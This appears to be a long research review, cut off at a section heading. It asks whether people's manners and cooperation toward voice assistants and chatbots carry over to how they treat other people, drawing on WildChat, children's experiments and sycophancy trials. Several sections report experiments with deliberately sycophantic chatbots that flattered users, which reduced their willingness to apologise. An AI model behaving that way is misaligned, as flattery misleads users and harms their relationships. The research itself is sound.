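WildChat offered only GPT-3.5 at first and added GPT-4 in 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three chats with each model. These users' last few chats with GPT-3.5 were very similar in form, with distances mostly near zero. The distances between those chats and their first few with GPT-4 were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as when people are new to a chatbot. The researchers think the new model may have led users to explore again.

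The comparison leaves room for other explanations. It measures how far the GPT-4 prompts were from the GPT-3.5 prompts, so someone who switched from one fixed form to another would score as high as someone who tried five new ones. These users also chose to try GPT-4. Some may have had a different or harder task, and people word their prompts differently for different tasks. A company could rule this out by moving a random half of its users to a new model.

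Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wording becomes fixed after five chats. Either the new model or people's reason for switching to it changed how they asked.

### Who used WildChat

WildChat's users reached it through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its ordinary ones. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, 14.5 percent of conversations were about programming and 21.6 percent were about creative writing, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 percent among comparable Copilot users. People who write many prompts may settle on a way of writing them faster than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week.

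WildChat also has no accounts, so researchers treat each hashed IP address as one user. This can merge a family on the same connection into one user who prompts in several ways. It can also count someone who changes networks as a new user with settled prompting habits, which would make habits seem to form faster than they do.

In the latest version of WildChat, 39 percent of conversations begin with one of a set of long templates that each recur at least 100 times. One template, which asks for descriptions to give to the image generator Midjourney, appears 145,547 times. Most of the common templates arrived after September 2024, too late to affect the work of Zhu and colleagues, but the Midjourney template came earlier. Anyone who pastes the same template into every chat will appear to have an extremely stable style.

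Hicke and Tomlinson found that removing the templates made little difference to the trends they measured in WildChat. The templates may affect wording more than length or subject. Reassuringly, though, two very different groups of users both changed little after their first chats. Copilot's records also identify people by account and browser, which is much more reliable than using an internet address.

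### Whether stable phrasing is a habit

Both research teams describe users' behaviour as habitual, and it is in the everyday sense of the word. Under the stricter definition, a familiar setting has to trigger the behaviour, and the behaviour has to persist without a reward. The logs fit the first condition reasonably well, because people return to the same empty text box and ask in much the same way, but they offer almost no evidence for the second.

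ChatGPT answered nearly every form of prompt throughout these studies, so people had little reason to change how they wrote them. In the logs, someone who keeps using a short prompt because it works looks the same as someone who uses it out of habit. WildChat also doesn't record whether users were happy with the answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether users deliberately chose to save effort or failed to find a better way to prompt.

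The move to GPT-4 also doesn't show whether these forms of prompting were habits. Many people apparently dropped them when they switched, even though the chat window was nearly identical, which might suggest that they weren't. But the new model may have been a change of setting, which can interrupt a habit. And because the old forms would still have worked, neither keeping nor dropping them tests whether they depended on a reward.

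OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025 comes closer to the right test. Zhu and colleagues note complaints from some users that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. Unlike the people who chose to try GPT-4, these users did not choose when to switch. Comparing the same people's prompts from before and after the change could therefore show whether they kept using forms that had clearly stopped working.

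### From 2023 and 2024 to current assistants

The evidence about individuals comes from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker. The WildChat users in the study by Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4. Rates of politeness or explicitness measured then are a poor guide to the present, because newer models can interpret shorter prompts and many more people now use chatbots.

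How quickly people settle on a way of asking may be a better guide, since it depends partly on how much effort they will put into finding a better one. If a model can handle even rougher prompts, they have less reason to look. People would then settle at least as quickly now as they did then, although nobody has yet repeated the analysis with recent chats.

It would also be harder to repeat. Many people who opened ChatGPT in 2023 had never used anything like it, so their first five chats came close to showing how beginners prompt. A person opening a new chatbot today has probably used another one and may already have settled prompting habits. Their prompting would then seem stable from their first chats with the new chatbot, and the evidence of how they learned would be in another company's records.

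People also use language models for more than chat. Shao and colleagues left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for delegating longer tasks, though they say such use is a large and growing part of what people do with AI at work. Someone who gives a model an hour-long task may write a careful page of instructions, then type "continue" several times. Counting the courtesies in each prompt would make that person look terse, even if the instructions began with "please".

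## Children, voice assistants and manners

A five-year-old may be learning to talk to a smart speaker while still learning how to ask other people for things, a skill adults already have when they start using an assistant. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that everyday conversation relies on linguistic routines, set phrases such as "please" and "how may I help you?" Children pick up some of these by listening, and parents drill them in others, such as "thank you" and "may I be excused?"

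If a child barks an order at a grandparent, somebody will probably object, but Alexa will play a song however rudely the child asks for it. Researchers suggested in 2022 that this lack of feedback could make rude speech seem normal, according to the IET's *AI voice assistants could negatively impact child development, research finds*. Despite the headline, this was an opinion, and the researchers had not measured how any child spoke.

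Children are also good at adapting their speech to the listener. Hiniker and colleagues cite studies in which two-year-olds used different strategies with strangers than with parents to make themselves understood, and very young bilingual children switched to the listener's language. So a child may well be able to speak one way to Alexa and another to a grandparent.

### The "bungo" experiment

Hiniker and colleagues tested whether children would use a word they had learned from a machine when talking to people. They made up the word so that no child would have heard it elsewhere. They recruited 22 children aged five to ten, from 19 families. Each child chatted with a cartoon robot or cactus on a tablet, while a hidden researcher spoke for it through a synthetic voice.

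The character told each child that it sometimes started speaking very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. After each minute of normal conversation, its speech dropped to less than a quarter of its usual speed until the child said the word. If a child asked "Can you speak faster?" instead, the character asked if they remembered the word. Fourteen children said "bungo" the first time the character slowed down, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

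The children then talked to the other cartoon character, a parent, and a researcher who interviewed them. Each sometimes spoke slowly, without mentioning the word, and would speed up if the child said it. Parents also repeated the test at home, usually within a day.

| Listener | Children who said "bungo" | Who recorded it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second cartoon character | 17 of 22 (77%) | Researchers, mostly from video |
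| Parent in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) | Researchers, mostly from video |
| Researcher in the lab | 4 of 22 (18%) | Researchers, mostly from video |
| Parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) | Parents, by email |

This is learning by negative reinforcement, because the word ended something annoying and the children came to use it more readily. Instruction also played a part, since the first character had told them the rule, but one boy tested it for himself. He asked the second character to speak faster and told it that the slow voice was "kind of creepy", but it stayed slow. When he tried "bungo", it sped up, and he said, "Oh, so that does work." A one-word command had worked after a question failed, much as "zip it" worked for the Bloom family.

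The parents also rewarded the children for saying the word, by speeding up and often by laughing. So the result at home shows that many children remembered the word and would still use it with a parent, but it doesn't show that they would have kept using it after it stopped working.

Carryover seems to depend on more than how much a new listener resembles the machine. Neither the parent nor the researcher was much like a cartoon cactus, but of the 13 children who said "bungo" to a parent, 11 did not say it to the researcher a few minutes later. Most children waited for the researcher to finish each slow question, although some stared, smirked or glanced at their parent.

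The children also used the word matter-of-factly with the cartoon characters, while 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent did so playfully or affectionately. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" and then tried the word with a smile. These children seem to have known that "bungo" was for machines, which seems to have been part of the fun of using it with a parent.

The procedure may explain some of the difference. The researcher always came after the parent, slowed down for only three questions, and was conducting an interview, which a child might hesitate to interrupt. Even so, the children did not automatically repeat the word whenever someone spoke slowly.

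### From a nonsense word to rudeness

In its summary of the experiment, the University of Washington (2021) answered "probably not" to the question of whether talking to Alexa affects how children communicate with people. That goes further than the evidence because, as GeekWire noted, the study did not directly address the worry about an abrupt tone.

"Bungo" isn't rude, and children can hardly say it without noticing, whereas they may not notice a curt tone, which would make it harder to drop when they talk to a person. But a silly new word is fun to try on a parent, so it may spread more easily than curtness. The setting also differs greatly from growing up with a smart speaker in the kitchen, since the whole lab visit lasted about 46 minutes on average.

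The study had no control group. It could still show where the children got the word "bungo", because they wouldn't have said it by chance. But without a group who learned the word from a person, we can't tell whether the children were being careful with a word a machine had taught them or were just shy with an adult they didn't know.

Researchers could test whether assistants make children ruder by randomly giving each child one that responds better either to curt commands or to courteous requests. An observer who didn't know which version each child had used would then record how the children spoke to other people. Hiniker told the university that assistants might still subtly affect children's tone, but also advised parents "not to worry".

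### What parents report and what researchers observe

*He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how children talk to a device at home. Garg and Sengupta interviewed 18 American families and collected logs from their Google Home speakers, covering an average of 58 weeks per family. The logs included recordings, so they could tell which family member had spoken. Children gave 10,315 of the commands.

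Children adapted their speech to what the smart speaker could understand by shortening their sentences, raising their voices and exaggerating sounds, sometimes after a parent had shown them how. Most needed a parent's help only in the first two or three months. In the logs of four families, however, children kept adapting their speech throughout the period, in about 80 percent of their commands. In interviews, parents in these families also said that their children often resorted to speaking loudly to make the device understand them.

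The evidence that children carried an aggressive tone over from the assistant to people comes only from the interviews. Parents in two of the four families said their children had started using that tone with friends and family. One mother said her son shouted when she didn't listen to him: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

The boy's mother may be right about the cause, but she was guessing, and the logs contain no conversations between her and her son. Five-year-olds like him shouted at inattentive parents long before smart speakers existed. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) mistakenly attributes the mother's remark to the "bungo" study, which makes one parent's impression look like a lab result.

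Children's own accounts of how they treat devices conflict. Almost none of the children Childwise had talked to said "please" or "thank you" to their devices, according to BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say*. But *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish schools in well-off areas, and 72 percent said they were polite to Alexa. None said they were impolite, and 70 percent thought it was unacceptable to be rude to it. Both results could be right if children think they can be polite without saying "please", as long as they aren't nasty.

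When researchers watch or record children, they find more rudeness. Andries and Robertson describe a 2020 study by Festerling and Siraj, who observed 27 German children aged 6 to 10 using voice assistants in groups. Some said "please" and "thank you", but more were unfriendly or aggressive, with remarks such as "you stupid thing". An audience of other children may have encouraged them. But in the Google Home logs, which recorded children with no researcher in the room, children over seven also often called the speaker stupid or dumb when it failed to understand or answer.

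Frustration seems to explain much of this. In interviews with Andries and Robertson, Scottish children who admitted being rude said it usually happened when the speaker didn't respond to a command, such as one to stop a song. They would then shout "Shut up!", sometimes several times. One child thought this was fine because Alexa is "just a robot". Another objected that "It's not nice to practise being not nice", a concern that worried parents largely share.

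None of these observations shows that children who insult a smart speaker are ruder to people. Even the studies that followed families over time were not designed to test this. In *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?*, Mascheroni followed 20 families with young children and found that how they communicated with a smart speaker depended on whether they saw it as more like a person or a machine. Garg and Sengupta sorted commands by purpose, such as playing music or asking questions. To detect a change in manners, researchers would need recordings of the same children talking to people before and after their family got a smart speaker, and similar recordings from families without one.

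### Chatbots and talking toys

Children have no need to shout at a device that understands normal speech, so the problem those two families described should become rarer with newer assistants. But a chatbot or toy that can hold a long conversation is more like a person than a 2018 smart speaker was, which could make carryover more likely.

Children have been rude to chatbots since at least 2008. Andries and Robertson describe a study from that year by Veletsianos and colleagues, in which American pupils aged 14 and 15 typed messages to a teaching assistant program. More than 40 percent of their interactions were inappropriate, ranging from impoliteness to sexually explicit language. The program was far more primitive than today's chatbots, so pupils might treat a modern one differently.

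There is little direct evidence on whether modern chatbots and AI toys affect children's manners with people. *Ask Me Anything* (2025), for example, studies children's attitudes towards a chatbot designed for their age group. A child can like and trust a chatbot without copying how it talks or speaking to a teacher the way they speak to the chatbot.

### Magic Word and Pretty Please

Companies responded to parents' worries before researchers had tested them. In 2017, the toymaker Mattel proposed Aristotle, a smart speaker that would carry out a request only if it included "please", but later abandoned the product. Childwise published its warning about children's manners in January 2018, and three months later Amazon (2018) announced Magic Word, which praises children for saying "please" to Alexa.

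If a child asks what the weather will be and adds "please", Alexa gives the forecast and says, "Thanks for asking so nicely." If the child says "thank you" afterwards, Alexa might answer "No worries" or "You're welcome". A spokeswoman told the BBC that the experts who advised Amazon against requiring "please" had found that this doesn't work with children.

Some children would prefer voice assistants to insist on manners. One Scottish girl told Andries and Robertson that if someone shouts "Shut up!", Alexa should refuse and carry on until they ask nicely.

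Google launched a similar feature, Pretty Please, in November 2018. In an example from *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* (Rincon, 2018), a user politely asks for a five-minute timer and hears "Thanks for asking so nicely" before it starts. Google turned the feature on for everyone whose voice its speakers could recognise, including adults.

Neither company offered evidence in its announcement that the feature changes how children speak, and no published study seems to have measured its effect. Amazon told the BBC that it would watch how parents and children reacted, which would show whether families liked the feature but not whether it made children politer. Amazon was still advertising Magic Word when it launched its children's speaker in Britain in 2021.

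Praising users for politeness can also discourage it. A writer for 9to5Google used to silence a kitchen timer by saying "Hey Google, thank you", which stopped the alarm without a reply. After Pretty Please arrived, the same words produced a chime and an awkward thank-you. Google intended the reply as a reward, but the writer found it so annoying that they switched to "stop" and said they had "learned to become curt".

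Young children may enjoy the praise more than this adult did. Simon Leggett, Childwise's research director, expected them to like the interaction, but thought older children might use the feature less because they would be more aware of talking to a robot. If so, the feature's effect could wear off as children grow up.

Another weakness is that these features reward polite words whatever the tone. Garg and Sengupta point out that a child can still speak angrily or sarcastically while using them. Thanking a child who screams "please" for "asking so nicely" is poor guidance on manners. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) makes a similar argument about polite machines, because speech conveys social meaning mainly through rhythm and intonation.

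Garg and Sengupta suggest that a speaker could also reward children for being polite to their families. But it would then have to listen to family conversations. Parents in six of the 18 families already muted or switched off their speakers when they weren't using them, because they feared the speakers would listen in.

### Whether "please" is wasted on a machine

The best argument for these features is that they give children practice at being polite. Small children may struggle to see why they can order Alexa around but not their grandmother, as Walk feared. If the rule is always to say "please", children don't have to work out the difference, and parents have only one rule to enforce.

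The main objection to routine courtesy toward devices is that it makes polite words less meaningful. Saying "please" to a person acknowledges that they have wishes of their own and might refuse. A smart speaker has no wishes to consider, so a child who is praised every time they say "please" to one may come to treat the word as just a way to get what they want.

People rarely say "please" when making everyday requests of each other, which gives this objection some support. A feature that praises every "please" rewards children for something most adults don't do.

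But parents already teach the same overuse when they ask "What's the magic word?", and their children presumably grow out of it. People also thank bus drivers and cashiers out of routine, and the thanks still mean something to the person thanked. A child can learn the routine first and understand the reason later.

The worry about commands and the hope for these features both assume that children carry habits over from machines to people. If children keep the two as separate as most of them did when they met the slow-speaking researcher, being bossy with Alexa should do little harm to their manners at school, and being praised by Alexa should do little good. Bluntness might still spread more than politeness, for instance because it saves a little effort on every request while praise may soon become boring, but that would be a reason to doubt that the features help.

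To test whether praising children for saying "please" to a voice assistant makes them politer to people, Amazon or Google could turn the praise on in a random half of homes whose parents agreed to take part. The companies could check their logs to see whether those children said "please" to the device more often, and whether they continued after the praise stopped. Teachers who didn't know which children had received the praise could record how each child asked for things in class. If the children became politer only to the device, parents would have less reason to value the feature, and perhaps less reason to worry that giving the device commands makes children ruder to people.

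## Whether adults carry over their conduct toward machines to people

Most adults have spent decades asking other people for things, so an assistant would have to change well-practised manners. Someone who orders Alexa about all evening might, for example, write a curt email the next morning. An assistant could also change more than manners. Someone who takes advantage of a machine might become more selfish with people, and someone who gets instant sympathy from a chatbot might start to expect it from friends. Any of these effects could occur without the others, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

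### Manners

The best-known study of adults' manners is *Thank You, Siri* (2019), by Nathan Burton and James Gaskin, who surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They expected to find that rudeness to assistants spreads to people, according to BYU, but found little sign of it. International Business Times reported that some people who got very angry at Siri were still nice to young children and pets.

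Burton and Gaskin think adults don't see current assistants as enough like people to carry over their conduct from one to the other. They expected a stronger effect with children, or with a robot that has expressive eyes and a moving head, but had tested neither. Gaskin told the university that "there is no need for adults to say 'please' and 'thank you'" to an assistant.

The study can't support that much confidence. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) described it as preliminary and limited to college students. More importantly, Burton and Gaskin didn't assign anyone to be rude or polite to an assistant, so they could only compare people who already differed. A student who shouts at Siri and is kind to friends might have been even kinder without Siri. And if years of using assistants had made every student slightly curter, comparing them with each other wouldn't show it.

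It would be a little odd if politeness to assistants had no relation to politeness to people. Courteous people are presumably courteous to most things, so the two should correlate somewhat even if assistants don't influence anyone. Perhaps people speak differently to devices, or perhaps the measures were too rough to detect the link. The sample was also fairly small for this purpose. With 274 people, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17, and will often miss anything weaker.

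Bernays and colleagues got a less comforting result when they randomly assigned American supervisors a tone to use while working with GPT-4o. Afterwards, the supervisors had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a critical testing step in a newly released product. They were asked to reply as they would in real life, without using AI. To detect violations, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and discarded the 19 replies that contained it.

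That left 151 emails. People who had blamed ChatGPT for its work wrote more hostile replies to Jamie (an average hostility rating of 2.08) than people who had praised it (1.21). Their emails also expressed more disappointment and more negative emotion overall. These gaps are 0.7 to 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for such a brief experience.

However, Bernays and colleagues report differences only between people who blamed the chatbot and people who praised it, not between either group and those who kept a neutral tone. The differences may therefore have arisen because blaming a chatbot made people harsher or because praising it made them kinder. Comparisons with the neutral group matter most because few people blame or praise chatbots much. In the Claude conversations from 2026, fewer than 1 percent of users were rude.

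The task also made carryover easy. Right after a session in which they were told to write as a displeased manager, participants had to write as a manager with good reason to be displeased. Some probably guessed that the study was about tone. The study and the wake-word experiments, in which "please" carried over from a robot to people moments later, suggest that a manner of speaking can carry over within a single sitting. Neither tested whether it lasts until the next day.

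### Cooperation

The best evidence that dealing with a machine changes how adults treat people comes from a game played for money. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates, and the least in the reverse case. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

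In two preregistered experiments, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds with one partner and then ten with another. The researchers told some players that the first partner was a bot and others that it was a human. It was always a simple program, so the supposed humans behaved the same way as the bots. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. The second partner was a real person, and the players were told so.

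The table gives odds ratios for the first game's effect on cooperation with the new human partner. A ratio below 1 means less cooperation.

| First partner | First experiment (2,053 people) | Second experiment (2,118 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot rather than supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Tit for tat rather than random | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated rather than random | 1.86 | 1.60 |
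| Always defected rather than random | No difference at first, then less cooperation | No difference at first, then less cooperation |

If a player would cooperate in 60 percent of rounds after facing a supposed human, an odds ratio of 0.74 means that the same player would cooperate in about 53 percent of rounds after facing a bot, and a ratio of 0.48 means about 42 percent.

Harrell and Traeger distinguish two effects. Emotional spillover is the drop in cooperation after facing a bot, whatever the bot did. Behavioural spillover is the influence of the first partner's strategy, which was about as strong when the partner was a bot as when it was a supposed human. The two effects can offset each other. Multiplying the second experiment's odds ratios (1.93 × 0.74) suggests that the odds of cooperating were about 1.4 times as high for people who had faced a tit-for-tat bot as for people who had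 faced a supposed human who chose at random. Interacting with a machine that reciprocates may therefore prepare people better for dealing with others than interacting with an erratic person does.

In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner faded within about five rounds. The harm from a partner who always defected appeared only in the fourth round and lasted to the end of the game.

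### Did players believe in the second partner?

The first experiment had a serious flaw. At the end, Harrell and Traeger asked players how strongly they believed each partner had been a real person. Those who had started with a bot were more doubtful about their second partner, who was human. If they thought they were still playing against a machine, their lower cooperation isn't evidence of how they treat people.

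The pairing may have made this worse. The researchers paired players from the same condition, so two people who had both just faced a bot that always defected might start by defecting against each other. Each could easily conclude that the other was another bot.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired players without regard to what had happened in their first game. The difference in suspicion disappeared overall, although people who had faced an always-defecting bot may still have been more doubtful than others. The effect of having faced a bot shrank, with the estimate moving from 0.48 to 0.74, but it didn't disappear, and adjusting for suspicion made little difference. This is a good fix but an imperfect one, because players gave their opinion of the second partner only after ten rounds together, when the partner's behaviour would already have influenced it.

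### Why facing a bot might matter

Harrell and Traeger suspected that bots dampen empathy and that this effect lasts into the next game. Before play began in the second experiment, they asked people how compassionate they felt toward their partner and how hard they were trying to see things from the partner's point of view. People reported less empathy for bots. Adjusting for this difference reduced the effect by about a third, moving the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. But the researchers measured empathy rather than varying it, so something else that goes with low empathy could be responsible. They also suggest that a bot may seem more predictable than a person, which would make the switch to a human partner unsettling.

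Every participant played a first game against either a bot or a supposed human, and none went straight to the second game. It is also possible that ten rounds with a supposed human made people more cooperative and ten rounds with a bot had no effect. In that case, time with a machine would be a missed chance to practise cooperation but would do no more harm than time spent alone.

The results also don't show that people's own conduct toward the bot carried over. Players treated bots worse, with odds of cooperating 0.35 and 0.52 times those with supposed humans, and over time they increasingly took advantage of bots that always cooperated. But Harrell and Traeger adjusted for each player's behaviour in the first game before estimating effects on the second. This adjustment removes, among other things, any tendency to stay selfish after being selfish to a bot, so the remaining effect comes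 from having faced a bot at all.

Playing against this bot was very different from using a conversational assistant. The bot was a picture of a robot and a series of moves. It couldn't talk, and communication generally helps people cooperate, which is one reason Harrell and Traeger expect that ChatGPT might have a different effect. The bot also competed with the player for money, whereas Alexa gains nothing when its owner loses. And the second game had the same rules as the first and began almost immediately, while a person who has just used a chatbot usually goes on to do something quite different with other people.

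### Unfair machines and lifelike ones

An AI's decisions can also affect how people respond to someone else's bad behaviour. In *AI-induced indifference*, which reports four experiments with 2,425 people in total, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) studied people who had received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a human. Those whom the AI had treated unfairly were less likely to punish a human wrongdoer later than those whom a human had treated unfairly. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that people blame an AI less for being unfair and so have less desire to punish injustice afterwards. One experiment used real incentives and found the effect even when the later decision came in a different context.

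The researchers call punishing a wrongdoer prosocial because it upholds a rule that benefits everyone. But someone who lets an unfair person off could equally be seen as tolerant, so punishing less isn't quite a decline in kindness. Harrell and Traeger also point out that these experiments had no neutral or generous AI for comparison. Being cheated by a person may have made people unusually keen to punish, while being cheated by an AI may have had little effect.

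Other experiments suggest that a very humanlike machine can lower people's opinion of humans. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes a series of experiments in which participants saw machines with strong emotional intelligence as more human, and then saw other people as less human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises an experiment by Kim and McGill in which participants who watched a video of a robot dancing were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than those who watched a robot moving objects.

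This complicates the usual prediction about lifelike assistants. Burton expected them to have more influence on how people treat each other, and these results are consistent with that. But Harrell and Traeger suggest that people might feel more empathy for a humanlike robot, which should reduce the harm to later cooperation. Both could be right if people treat a lifelike machine better but also come to see other people as less special. Researchers would have to measure both effects in the same experiment to find out.

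### What people expect of each other

A chatbot that always takes its user's side could change what the user thinks other people owe them. Someone who believes they did nothing wrong in an argument will wait for the other person to apologise.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot built on GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds.

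Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make things better and change something about themselves. The table shows how ratings after a sycophantic reply differed from those after a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
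| Imagined dispute, labelled as from a human or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a sycophantic one.

The main difficulty is that the live chat experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first may have made people less willing to apologise, or the second may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

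In the second experiment, sycophancy influenced people just as much when they thought a human had written the reply, even though they trusted human advisers more. A flattering friend could therefore do the same damage, but the 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well differ.

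*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame is different from willingness to apologise, but it makes it more likely that some of their effect came from the critical chatbot.

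In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. The sycophantic group expected to need more effort to make that person understand and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

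The same team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. It assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These are some of the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups:

| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic AI |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
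| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

So people were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but just as sociable. The drop in satisfaction was correlated with a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other people. This fits the idea that the chatbot raised their standards for human company. But satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the group without AI didn't fill in the surveys that measured it, so the trial can't show whether the sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot.

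Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships), or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People in the chatbot group had a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

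Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a good one, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. A weaker version of this correlation appeared among people who attributed a mind to the word games, so part of it may come from people who readily attribute minds to things and report effects. The study had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

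In the four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were socialising less with other people by the end, even after adjusting for how much they had socialised at the start. But some people could have used ChatGPT more because they were already socialising less that month.

Participants in all of these trials reported how they felt about other people or how often they saw them, but none of the trials recorded how participants spoke to anyone. Their answers don't show whether they became less polite, since a person can find friends less satisfying and still be polite to them.

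### Reconciling the results on manners and cooperation

Burton and Gaskin found little evidence that people who are ruder to assistants are also ruder to people. In two large experiments, Harrell and Traeger tested whether facing a machine instead of a person makes someone less cooperative, however they treated the machine, and found an effect. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies tested different things. If using an assistant slightly lowered everyone's regard for others, whether they were polite or rude to it, Burton and Gaskin would have found nothing and Harrell and Traeger would still have found their effect.

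The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. On a rough conversion, the bot effect in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment is about 0.17 standard deviations. A survey of 274 people would have less than a one in three chance of detecting a link that weak.

Timing may matter even more. Harrell and Traeger measured behaviour within minutes of the first game, while Burton and Gaskin measured how polite people were in general. An effect that fades within an hour would show up in the game but not in a general measure. The hostile emails in the study by Bernays and colleagues fit this explanation, since they show manners carrying over when people are tested right after using the chatbot.

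Other people's reactions probably also keep people polite. A person who snaps at a colleague sees how the colleague reacts and has to work with them the next day, while a player who defects against an anonymous stranger online loses nothing beyond the game. People also know what politeness requires, but they have to guess whether a stranger will cooperate. A bad experience with the last partner is some guide to that, even if that partner was a bot.

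These explanations predict different results. If Harrell and Traeger's effect depends on timing, it should vanish when the second game takes place a day later. If it depends on reputation, it should shrink when players know they will meet afterwards, even if the second game follows immediately. If people are affected by facing a machine rather than by being rude to one, then assigning them to be curt or courteous to the same assistant should have little effect on how they later treat people, and replacing the assistant with a person should have a larger one.

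### A long trial of the strong claim

None of these experiments tested whether assistants lastingly change how their users treat other people, because none varied which wording an assistant rewarded and then tracked for months how its users treated people. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful model for such a study because it combined random assignment with repeated use, and 84 percent of the people given an AI completed every session.

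A trial of the strong claim would need four groups. The first would get a voice assistant that carries out curt commands at once but takes three seconds longer over courteous requests, a delay long enough to notice in a single exchange. The second would get the reverse, and the third an assistant that responds to both equally fast. The fourth would have no assistant and use ordinary timers, switches and search engines. The researchers should assign each household to a single group, because people who live together share a speaker.

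After six months, the researchers would reverse the delays and tell everyone. People who kept barking orders even though this now got them slower replies would have formed a habit in the strict sense. The group with no assistant would show whether using one matters at all, which the game experiments can't show.

Researchers should measure conduct toward people by observing behaviour, because few people describe themselves as rude. For instance, participants could phone a booking line to rearrange an appointment and speak to someone who doesn't know which group they are in. Raters who also don't know the participants' groups could then score the transcripts. On a different day, participants could play a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The researchers would take these measurements before the trial, after one month, after six months, and three months after taking back the assistants.

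The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 1,570 people in each. If conduct at the start correlated at 0.7 with conduct at the end, adjusting for it would cut this to about 800. Allowing for a third of participants to drop out, four groups would need roughly 4,800 people, and more if members of the same household behaved alike. The main possible results would have quite different meanings:

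| Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| The group rewarded for curtness is curter to the assistant but not to people | People keep a separate register for machines |
| It is also curter to people at six months, but not three months after the assistants have gone | Manners carry over only while people use the assistant |
| It is still curter to people three months after the assistants have gone | The strong claim is right |
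| All three groups with assistants treat people worse than the group without, and equally so | Using an assistant matters, but the wording it rewards does not |
| No group differs in its treatment of people | Any effect on adults' conduct over six months is probably very small |

The hardest part would be recruiting the group without an assistant. Many adults already use chatbots at work, and those who would give them up for six months are unlikely to be typical. The researchers could let everyone keep their usual chatbot and withhold only the home voice assistant from this group, but then they would be testing the effect of one more assistant on people who already have several.

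## When shaping a user's habits is wrong

Even a trial that proved assistants change their users' manners would not show that developers had done anything wrong, because people change each other's manners all the time. A waiter who smiles more at customers who say "please" may be making them more polite, and few customers would object. Whether it is acceptable for a developer to do the same with an assistant depends partly on how the influence works.

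### Kinds of influence

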